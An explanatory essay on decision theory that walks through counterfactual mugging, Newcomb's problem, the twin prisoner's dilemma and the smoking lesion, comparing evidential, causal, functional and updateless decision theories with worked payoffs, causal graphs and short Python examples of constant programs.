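# Acausal influence and control over the utility of counterfactual situations

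## What does it mean to influence a situation one does not observe?

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A predictor, which is a person or process that forecasts the agent's choices without error, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent, who knows this and the rules, must decide whether to pay.

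Nesov (2009) posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and ruled out the easy ways around it. The predictor is honest, so the agent gains nothing by doubting the story. The offer is never repeated, so paying cannot earn better treatment next time. The agent first hears of the game after the coin toss, too late to bind itself by contract. An agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing later to make up for it.

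The case for paying comes from the way things stood before the toss. Decision theorists rate an uncertain prospect by its expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is for the agent) by its probability, and add up the products. With one unit of utility per dollar, the agent's options compare like this:

| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Ex ante value |
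|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top figure on the right is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Each row describes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, such as handing over the money. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility before the agent observes anything. Paying has the higher ex ante value even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q, the paying policy is worth 5,000q − 50 and the refusing policy is worth 5,000(1 − q), since a predictor that errs will sometimes reward an agent who would refuse. Paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

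So before the toss, it looks good to be a payer. Once the coin lands tails, the $10,000 belongs to a counterfactual situation, one that was possible before the toss but that the agent now knows is not actual. If the agent's readiness to pay still affects what it would have received there, it does so without any physical route, because paying on tails has no physical effect on what happens on heads. Such a link is usually called acausal influence, meaning that an outcome depends on the agent's choice or policy without a causal path from the act to the outcome. Much of the dispute is over whether this should be called influence at all.

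### Distant, hidden and counterfactual situations

An agent can fail to observe a situation in several easily confused ways. The situation can be actual but distant, as when an exact twin of the agent faces the same decision in another room. The agent cannot see or signal the twin, but the two will decide alike, so the agent learns what the twin does by making its own decision. The situation can also be actual but hidden, like the contents of a sealed box that a predictor filled or left empty yesterday based on its forecast of the agent's choice. In both cases, the agent does not know a fact that affects how much money it will receive.

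In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows the coin landed tails, so it can't later discover the $10,000 that depended on heads, as it might by opening a sealed box or receiving a message. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the problem reports a distinction that divides cases in nearly the same way. In "all-upside" cases, among which the entry counts the sealed box, an agent that reasons from the earlier standpoint does better in the situation it is actually in. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves of the agent.

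An argument that an agent should take account of its twin or the sealed box therefore doesn't show that it should take account of the case where the coin landed heads. Perhaps one principle covers all three cases, as many defenders of paying think, but the last step needs separate support. The two best-known theories of rational choice disagree about the box and the twin, so those two cases come first.

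### Newcomb's problem: the hidden box

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

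Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

V(A) = Σ prob(Sᵢ | A) · D(Sᵢ)

where the Sᵢ are the possible outcomes, D(Sᵢ) is the desirability of each, and prob(Sᵢ | A) is its probability given that the agent performs A. With a perfect predictor the sum comes to $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent leaves the thousand where it is. Perfection is not needed for this. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through a predictor that is right 75% of the time, and one-boxing is still worth $750,000 against $251,000.

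Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing it does now can put money into the box or take money out, so the probability p that the box is full must be the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. The theories differ here only over whether p may differ between the two acts.

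Two-boxers can also argue from dominance, without using probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Taking both is better in either case, so the agent should do so. This form of argument works only when the act makes no relevant difference to which state obtains. For example, a student who skips revision because an evening off is more pleasant whether they pass or fail is reasoning badly, since revision changes the chance of passing. Two-boxers take "relevant difference" to mean causal difference, and on that reading the argument for taking both boxes works. One-boxers deny that only causal differences matter.

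Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006, gives one of the more vivid defences of the denial. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) asks his audience to assume a deterministic universe, where each total state leads to only one possible future. He defines a property that a state of the universe has if and only if physical law leads from that state to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had that property a billion years ago, and if he keeps his hand down, it did not. He neither changes nor causes the past, but he claims exactly as much choice about the past property as about his hand. The opaque box is a practical version of this case, since the predictor's forecast rests on a past state of the world that leads to one choice or the other. According to a review of *Good and Real*, Drescher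 calls this link a "subjunctive means-end relation", which ties an action to a desired state of affairs without any causal connection between them.

Drescher concedes that he has no precise theory of this relation, only cases that a good theory would have to answer in certain ways. The raised hand example shows only that an outcome can depend on an act, in a clear sense, without being an effect of it. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that only effects give reasons to act.

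The fact that one-boxers end up richer doesn't settle the matter either. Two-boxers think the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, which Drescher compares to an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. He replies that the exam candidate doesn't know about the marking scheme, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem does and can choose accordingly. But the box is already full or empty by the time the agent learns of the scheme, which is all the two-boxer claims. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey of professionals, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the entry *Newcomb's problem* in Kris Yotam's wiki.

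### The twin prisoner's dilemma: the distant copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, uses the same sums of money for a game between two people. Each sits alone and may take $1,000 or decline it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. Declining is what game theorists call cooperating, and taking the money is defecting. The agent's own winnings are:

| | The other declines | The other takes |
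|---|---|---|
| Agent declines | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin version, which Lewis credits to Nozick, the other player is so like the agent that the two will almost certainly make the same choice. Each cares only about their own money. Dominance again favours taking the thousand, since the agent gains $1,000 in either column, and a CDT agent takes it. For an EDT agent, declining is strong evidence that the twin also declines, so the agent compares roughly $1,000,000 for declining with roughly $1,000 for taking the thousand. If the twin is a perfect copy, the top-right and bottom-left cells are impossible.

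Lewis argues that this is Newcomb's problem with the trappings changed. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. In fact nobody need predict anything: it is enough that the million depends on some process from which one could have predicted the choice. An excellent process of that sort would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same position. The likeness can be poor, too. Let a be the agent's confidence that the other takes the thousand given that the agent takes it, and b its confidence that the other declines given that the agent declines. By EDT's reckoning declining is better when

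1,000,000b > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000

which holds when the average of a and b exceeds 0.5005. A replica scarcely more reliable than a coin is enough to set the two theories at odds.

Lewis would take the thousand however similar the players were. He concludes that anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and that anyone who two-boxes should defect. That seems right, and it means the same reasoning applies to the hidden box and the distant twin. Drescher argues that two people should cooperate if each knows that the other is competent. Each can predict the other's choice by working out the correct one, just as one can predict someone else's sum by doing the addition, and so can expect the other to cooperate if correct reasoning leads to cooperation. He admits that such exact symmetry may be rare in real life.

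### Why both theories refuse after tails

EDT and CDT disagree about the box and the twin but agree about counterfactual mugging, because both usually take updating for granted. Updating means revising one's probabilities in light of what one has observed. Before the toss, the agent assigns heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. After seeing tails, it assigns 1 to tails and 0 to heads, and then evaluates its acts using the new probabilities.

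Under CDT, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, because paying causes the loss of $100 and has no other effect. EDT gives the same figures. Paying is still strong evidence about the predictor, since an agent that pays on tails is one the predictor would have rewarded on heads. But EDT weights that reward by the probability of heads given that the agent pays and has seen tails, which is zero, so V(pay) = 1 × (−100) + 0 × 10,000 = −100. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the act is evidence about a box the agent is going to open, the act here is evidence about a payment the agent already knows it will not receive.

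LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent on this problem, because agents of either kind refuse when the request comes but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Nesov describes how an agent with advance notice could avoid this by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if the predictor asks for $100 and the agent refuses. After tails, the choice is then between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so agents of every kind pay. Signing is worth $4,950 in expectation, provided the predictor takes the contract into account. The LessWrong entry reports general agreement that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so, and the dispute is about agents that never had the chance.

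For CDT, it matters how far "in advance" an agent commits. Cooper and colleagues point out that if Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist choosing the best commitment at any later age will still plan to two-box, because the commitment comes too late to affect the forecast. They use "*ex ante* optimal policy" to mean the policy that looks best by EDT's standard, where it is enough for the policy to correlate with the forecast.

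### Choosing without updating

An updateless agent behaves as if it had signed the contract, without needing to sign one. It chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before observing anything, and keeps to it afterward. It therefore pays when the coin lands tails, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950, against 0 for refusing, as the table at the head of the section shows. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, argues that the decision logically affects both the heads-universe and the tails-universe, that the two have equal weight, and that learning which one the agent is in changes neither fact.

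Wei Dai first proposed this on LessWrong in August 2009, five months after Nesov's problem. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines the agent as a program that receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. For each possible output, the program considers what would follow, in every process it cares about, from returning that output on that input. One such process is a predictor that works out the program's output. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with the two sides of the coin exchanged. The agent starts with $100. If it returns "give $100", it ends with nothing where the predictor asks for the money and $10,100 where the predictor rewards it, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it keeps $100 in both cases, so the difference is the same $4,950. The program never sets the probability of the other branch to zero.

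An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes. A policy can assign different actions to different observations, and in ordinary problems the best policy does. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one after another from an urn with five red and five white balls, while the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. The policy that scores best by the initial probabilities is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would state the same probabilities. Updateless choice and ordinary updating differ only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what it gets after another, as when a predictor rewards the agent on heads for what it would do on tails.

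Few of these ideas were entirely new in 2009. Cooper and colleagues trace the *ex ante* way of judging actions to the philosopher David Gauthier's work of 1989. A reader pointed out in a comment under Nesov's post that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007 how Joshua Von Korff arrived at a problem much like counterfactual mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a related theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. Under it, an agent looks for the output of its decision procedure that would be best wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Dai's first version was flawed because it picked an output only for the input actually received. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, he fixed this in February 2010 by having the agent compare whole policies. The fix makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, because only one observation, the request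 for $100, calls for a decision.

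## How does acausal reasoning differ from reasoning on a causal graph?

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable in a problem and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so the graph has arrows from pressure to needle and from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. Each node also has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it.

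A causal graph distinguishes between observing a variable and setting it. Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop should expect a storm, because the drop is evidence of low pressure, but pushing the needle down gives no reason to expect one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that the needle is low, and P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability of a storm if somebody forces the needle low.

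*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains how to compute a "do" probability when the variable is an agent's act. We cut the arrows leading into the act's node, set the node to the value under consideration, and follow the remaining arrows forward to see what changes. Anything not downstream of the act keeps its original probability. This operation is called an intervention, and a CDT agent compares its options by performing one for each.

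### Newcomb's problem with the arrows cut

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition is a common cause of the act and the prediction, so the graph has the same structure as in the barometer case. Arrows run from the predisposition to the act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from the contents and the act to the payoff. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent acts on its predisposition and considers itself equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

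An agent that conditions on its act reasons backwards along the arrow from predisposition to act. One-boxing shows that it is a one-boxer, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. An agent that intervenes has cut that arrow. Its act now tells it nothing about its predisposition, and the box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 whatever it does. The options are then worth:

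| | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on the act (CDT) | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both agents can use the same graph and the same probabilities. They disagree only about whether to cut the arrow.

### A node for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the makeshift "predisposition" with something more definite. It gives every ordinary variable a partner node, called its mechanism, whose value determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to the agent's policy when there is only one decision. If a predictor has studied the agent, the mechanism of the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule.

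Write D for the decision, P for the prediction and U for the payoff, with a tilde for the mechanism of each. Two routes lead from the decision rule to the money:

- D̃ → D → U, through what the agent does;
- D̃ → P̃ → P → U, through what the predictor expected it to do.

With E for expected value and Obs for whatever the agent has observed before deciding, the three theories tell an agent to maximise these quantities:

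- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

In Newcomb's problem the agent has observed nothing relevant, so only the treatment of D and D̃ matters. An EDT agent conditions on D. Its decision is evidence about its decision rule, the rule is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction affects the payoff, so the agent takes both routes into account and chooses one box. A CDT agent sets D by intervention, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. The decision then carries no information about the rule or the prediction. Only the last step of the upper route, D → U, remains, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 through that step.

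An FDT agent sets D̃ instead. This cuts no arrow between D̃ and the prediction, so the change reaches both the prediction and the act. The agent therefore takes one box and expects $990,000, as the EDT agent does. The EDT agent reaches that answer by inferring its rule from its act. Like a CDT agent, the FDT agent only follows arrows forward, but it starts from a node further upstream.

In this problem, the arrow from the rule to the prediction can represent ordinary physical causation, since the predictor examined the agent yesterday. A causal decision theorist can accept this arrow, but objects that an agent choosing today cannot set a node that the predictor examined yesterday.

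*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the intervention in a slightly different place. Its agent thinks of itself as computing a mathematical function, and intervenes on the function's output for the inputs it has. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If an agent imagines its own calculator showing something else, it should imagine the other one differing too. This doesn't apply to their colour if both just happen to be pink, because if the owner of one had bought a green model, the other would still be pink.

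The theories also differ in how an agent could ever learn the numbers that go into the formulas. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an EDT agent could get them by watching similar agents face the problem and recording what each did and won. A CDT agent would need a randomised trial, in which someone outside the system assigns acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. For FDT the question would be what happens if every existing instance of the agent's code gave a different output, and nobody has described an experiment that would settle that, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula works if someone supplies a graph of what depends on the function's output, but they have no general method for drawing one. (One line of research tries to do without the graph by having the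 agent search for proofs about its own output.)

### When the agent can see the million

Unlike CDT, FDT does not condition on observations, and it treats a logical connection as if it were causal. A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes separates the effects of these two differences, but the original problem does not.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see $1,000 in one box and whether the other box holds $1,000,000. The predictor put the million there if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Suppose the agent sees the million.

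The graph gains an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent now observes what the predictor did. An EDT agent conditions on that observation. This closes the backward route through D̃, since the agent's act was informative about the prediction only while the prediction was unknown. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. A CDT agent also takes both, by the formula above. (MacDermott and colleagues write in one sentence that the CDT agent takes one box here, but this is evidently a slip, since it takes both in their summary table.) The FDT agent doesn't condition on having seen the million. It compares whole decision rules, and the rule of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000, against $11,000 for the rule of taking it, so the agent leaves the $1,000 even though it can see it.

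Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent that sees a full box and reasons that its current thoughts are the procedure it runs on seeing one, and that the predictor has anticipated where those thoughts lead. If they led to taking both boxes, the agent would probably be looking at an empty box. So when the agent imagines acting differently, it also imagines seeing something different.

Logical causation plays no part in this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that CDT would also leave the $1,000 if it intervened on the decision rule and ignored the observation, because the arrow from rule to prediction represents ordinary causation. Both changes to CDT are necessary. An agent that chose a whole rule but still conditioned on the million being there would know that the rule could no longer affect the million, so it would pick a rule that takes both boxes.

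The wording of the problem matters more here than in the original. Suppose the predictor had to forecast whether the agent would take one box, and the agent followed the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it would fill the box and the agent would take both. If it forecast two-boxing, it would leave the box empty and the agent would take one. Either forecast would be wrong, so no predictor could be accurate about this agent. On a causal graph, the decision and the prediction would affect each other, forming a loop. The loop disappears if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million. It would then forecast that this agent would take both boxes, and so leave the box empty. The agent would take only the empty box and get nothing.

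### Two notions of cause in the twin's dilemma

Logical causation matters when the agent faces a copy of itself, such as a twin running identical source code in a separate room. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to intervene on the agent's decision rule. On a physical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles to only on the agent's own machine. This cuts the agent's rule off from the shared code upstream of both rules, so the twin's rule stays the same. On a logical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs. Changing the agent's rule therefore also changes the twin's, and the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's.

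Under the physical reading, an agent that chooses whole rules and ignores its observations still defects, because it has no relevant observations to ignore and its rule has no effect on the twin. Under the logical reading, it cooperates. An EDT agent cooperates on either graph, because its action is evidence about the shared code, and so about what the twin does, regardless of which node an intervention would set.

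Combining the three ways of calculating with the choice of whether to update gives six theories, and MacDermott and colleagues report what each recommends:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
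| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Every updateless theory takes one box in transparent Newcomb, and every theory that updates takes both. In the twin's dilemma, updating makes no difference, and the only theories that defect are the two that use physical causation.

Counterfactual mugging belongs with transparent Newcomb. The agent's rule affects the forecast through ordinary physical causation, so an agent that chooses its rule without conditioning on the coin having landed tails will pay the $100, even if it considers only physical causes. The appeal to copies and logical dependence, which is central to the argument for cooperating with a twin, does not by itself give an agent a reason to pay.

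### Smoking, lesions and correlation

EDT cooperates in the twin's dilemma because of correlation alone, so that problem alone doesn't show a need for logical causation. The standard problem used to show the need is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't tell whether it has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

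The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the lesion replacing the two-boxing predisposition and freedom from cancer replacing the full box. If the agent takes the correlation at face value, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. Most people find this absurd, since refraining doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and takes both boxes for the same reason. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a consistent agent must either smoke and take both boxes or refrain and take one.

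FDT recommends a different combination, which is to take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction but none to the cancer, because the predictor works out what the agent's reasoning will produce and the lesion does not. When the agent imagines its decision function giving a different output, the forecast changes in the imagined situation but the chance of cancer stays the same. They support the distinction with a test that even a CDT agent should accept. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the forecast, because the commitment would cause the million to appear. It would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because that would not protect it from cancer.

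Evidentialists have a good answer to the smoking case, usually called the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, then an agent that notices the desire already has evidence that it has the lesion. Among people with the same desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain, so the act adds no evidence and EDT permits smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. They observe that in a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. The example works only if the agent knows neither its own desires nor that everyone around it decides differently. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it.

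The replacement example is a blackmail letter. A house may have termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it does, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. The predictor explains all this in the letter. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, even with perfect self-knowledge, because given the letter, paying implies that the house has no termites and refusing implies that it does. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, and anyone who can predict such an agent can collect money from it whenever its house has none.

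This example shows that an agent can go wrong by following correlations, but the fault lies partly in updating on the letter. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. An agent with a policy of paying expects to lose 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t), since it gets the letter only when the house is sound. An agent with a policy of refusing expects to lose 1,000,000t. So an updateless evidentialist, who conditions on the policy and not on the letter, also refuses to pay, without using a causal graph. The strong case against ordinary EDT therefore does not apply to updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observed frequencies, and its advice seems to them to differ from FDT's only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are badly posed.

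### Is it influence?

The formulas determine what each agent will do, but not whether an agent that cooperates with its twin has influenced the twin or only learned something about it.

The case for acausal influence is strongest when an agent and its copy cannot act differently. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Given the same inputs, the agents match in every detail, so neither can ever collect a reward for doing something the other does not do. Whatever one decides to do, the other does too, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by control.

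A CDT agent in this position assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating, and values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1. If it thinks the twin will almost certainly defect, with p = 0.01, it values its own cooperation at 0.02, even though it knows that it will receive 2 if it cooperates. The 0.02 is an average that includes an outcome the agent knows is impossible, in which it cooperates and its twin defects. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, while holding fixed that the sum is 7336.

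Causal decision theorists reply that comparing options requires holding fixed whatever the act does not causally affect. This includes the twin's choice, however closely it matches the agent's own. On this view, cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates but does not make the twin cooperate, just as holding up a barometer's needle does not prevent a storm.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem that does not rest on dominance. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, it would take both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty. So it can be sure now that a better-informed version of itself would take both, and it seems sensible to follow the advice of someone who wants the same things and knows more.

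That argument counts against an EDT agent, which would take both boxes if it could see inside. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such an agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid learning whether the box is full. The better-informed self is in transparent Newcomb, where an FDT agent leaves the $1,000, so the argument doesn't count against FDT unless the causalist first shows that taking both boxes is right when the million is in plain view. Many people find that obvious, but it is the point in dispute.

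Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, constructed a case that puts the causalist on the defensive. It attaches money to the kind of link with the past that Drescher described with his raised hand. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic. Let H be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, necessitates that the agent keeps its arm down. The agent may raise its arm or not, and each option is a bet on H:

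| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, H is false and it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, H is true and it wins $1. No other result is possible. But the agent can't affect the past or the laws, so a CDT agent gives H the same probability h whatever it does. It values raising its arm at 11h − 1 and keeping it down at 11h − 10, so it raises its arm and loses $1, as it knew it would.

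Kment, who sympathises with the causalist about Newcomb's problem, agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down, and proposes a mixture of the two theories. The agent should use EDT to assess an option on the assumption that facts outside its causal influence already determine what it will do, and CDT on the opposite assumption. The option's overall value is the average of the two assessments, weighted by how likely the agent thinks such determination is. An agent certain that its act is predetermined would then follow EDT throughout, and two deterministic programs that knew they were deterministic would cooperate. A drawback is that Kment has to restrict the dominance principle, on which much of the argument for taking both boxes relies.

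A committed evidentialist may see no need to ask what an agent influences. If the agent knows how probable each outcome is given each option, it can choose without deciding which of those probabilities reflect its influence. This approach needs neither a special node for the decision function nor a theory of logical causation. That simplicity is attractive, but the blackmail letter case limits it, because the evidentialist still has to say which observations to condition on. An evidentialist who declines to talk of influence also has not shown that the twin's choice depends on the agent's in the way causalists deny. The case of the deterministic twins counts strongly against CDT, because it makes it hard to keep treating the other twin's choice as fixed, but it does not decide between FDT and a form of evidentialism that gives the same advice.

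### Twins that are not quite identical

The difference between FDT and evidentialism matters in practice when two agents match imperfectly, as they nearly always would. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that FDT agents would not cooperate in such cases. The full FDT calculation is far too large for any real agent, so each agent approximates it with its own shortcuts and computing power. Two agents that approximate it differently are computing different functions, so they have different nodes on the graph. Both nodes lie downstream of the ideal theory, but neither lies downstream of the other. Intervening on one agent's node therefore does not affect the other agent, and defecting is better by the same amount as it is for a CDT agent.

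An evidentialist in the same position can still treat the output of one approximation as evidence about the output of the other, because the two have a common source. If the evidence is strong enough, the agent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that matches one's choice 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But these calculations use conditional probabilities, which an FDT agent may use only if its graph has an arrow from its own node to the opponent that encodes the 90% match.

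FDT's definition of its node strengthens the objection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the node stands for the output of the procedure when run on this agent's own model of the world. On a strict reading, a twin that uses the same procedure but has slightly different beliefs is computing something else.

One reply is that the agent can't be sure the two procedures differ. Let r be the probability that both agents compute exactly the same function, and suppose their choices are otherwise independent. With the payoffs just used, the FDT agent should cooperate if r is above 1/2. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, where cooperation brings $1,000,000 and defection an extra $1,000, it should cooperate if r is above 1/1,000. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* rejects this reply because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, which would make the chance of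 an exact match negligible. That seems right for independently built agents, though in Lewis's version the chance would have to be below 1/1,000 for FDT to favor defection.

Perhaps both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, including the prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, they would still have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in precisely the same place to count as running the same function. This very demanding standard comes from treating each node as a complete table of what the agent would do in every situation. If the node covered only the situation at hand, a disagreement about some unrelated problem would not matter, but small differences in how the agents see the present problem still would.

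A more ingenious reply has each agent pretend to be the ideal theory. Every approximation is downstream of the ideal, so an agent that imagines setting the ideal's output can imagine partly affecting its opponent. But if both agents do this, each thinks of itself as the ideal theory facing an imitator. Each expects the imitator to cooperate because the imitator thinks it faces an equal, so both conclude that they can safely defect, and they do.

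The objection is weaker against predictors than against twins. If a predictor models the agent accurately, including its shortcuts, then the forecast is downstream of the agent's own node, and errors in the model only weaken the connection. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about imperfect predictors, such as the 99% accurate one in their version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor that judges character well but doesn't trace the agent's reasoning raises the same doubts as a near-twin. The objection therefore weakens the case for cooperation between similar agents more than the case for one-boxing, and it applies to counterfactual mugging only to the extent that the forecast relies on something looser than a model of the agent.

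Evidentialism does not guarantee cooperation. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* acknowledges that two agents might approximate their theory so badly that they overlook the correlation between them, or might develop from such different starting points that little correlation exists. It claims only that, other things being equal, an agent that conditions will cooperate with similar opponents more reliably than one that intervenes.

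A commenter on the post thought it took the rules for logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model to predict well what follows from a decision, and they may draw them in whatever way serves that purpose. If two agents nearly always choose alike because they reason alike, the sensible graph has one node for their shared reasoning, with a little noise between that node and each act. This restores cooperation between near-twins, and it is how most people would model two calculators of different makes. But FDT has no rule for when two procedures are similar enough to share a node, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that it is unclear how to put logical relations into a graph at all. Until there is such a rule, whoever draws the graph has to judge how closely the two agents' choices will match, and an evidentialist can use the same judgement without the graph.

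## How can an agent control what logic has already fixed?

FDT needs someone to draw the graph of what depends on the agent's decision. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes an agent that works out these dependencies itself by proving theorems. Nesov builds on a procedure by another LessWrong contributor, Vladimir Slepnev, and on Wei Dai's program that chooses its own output. Dai left reasoning about consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev and Nesov replace it with formal proof, in a setting where the agent seems to have nothing left to control.

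### Programs without inputs

A constant program takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. Newcomb's problem can be written as a constant program that returns the agent's winnings. In the version below, `agent()` is the agent's own program, which returns 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both.

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
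    return opaque + extra
```

The first line of the calculation represents the effect of the predictor's forecast, and the second represents the agent's act. `agent()` is also a constant program, though it may look like a quantity that could vary. If we replace both calls to `agent()` with its code, we get one block of code with no inputs, which returns the same number every time it runs.

In Nesov's next version, the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which gives the same output as `agent()` but may otherwise look nothing like it.

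```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

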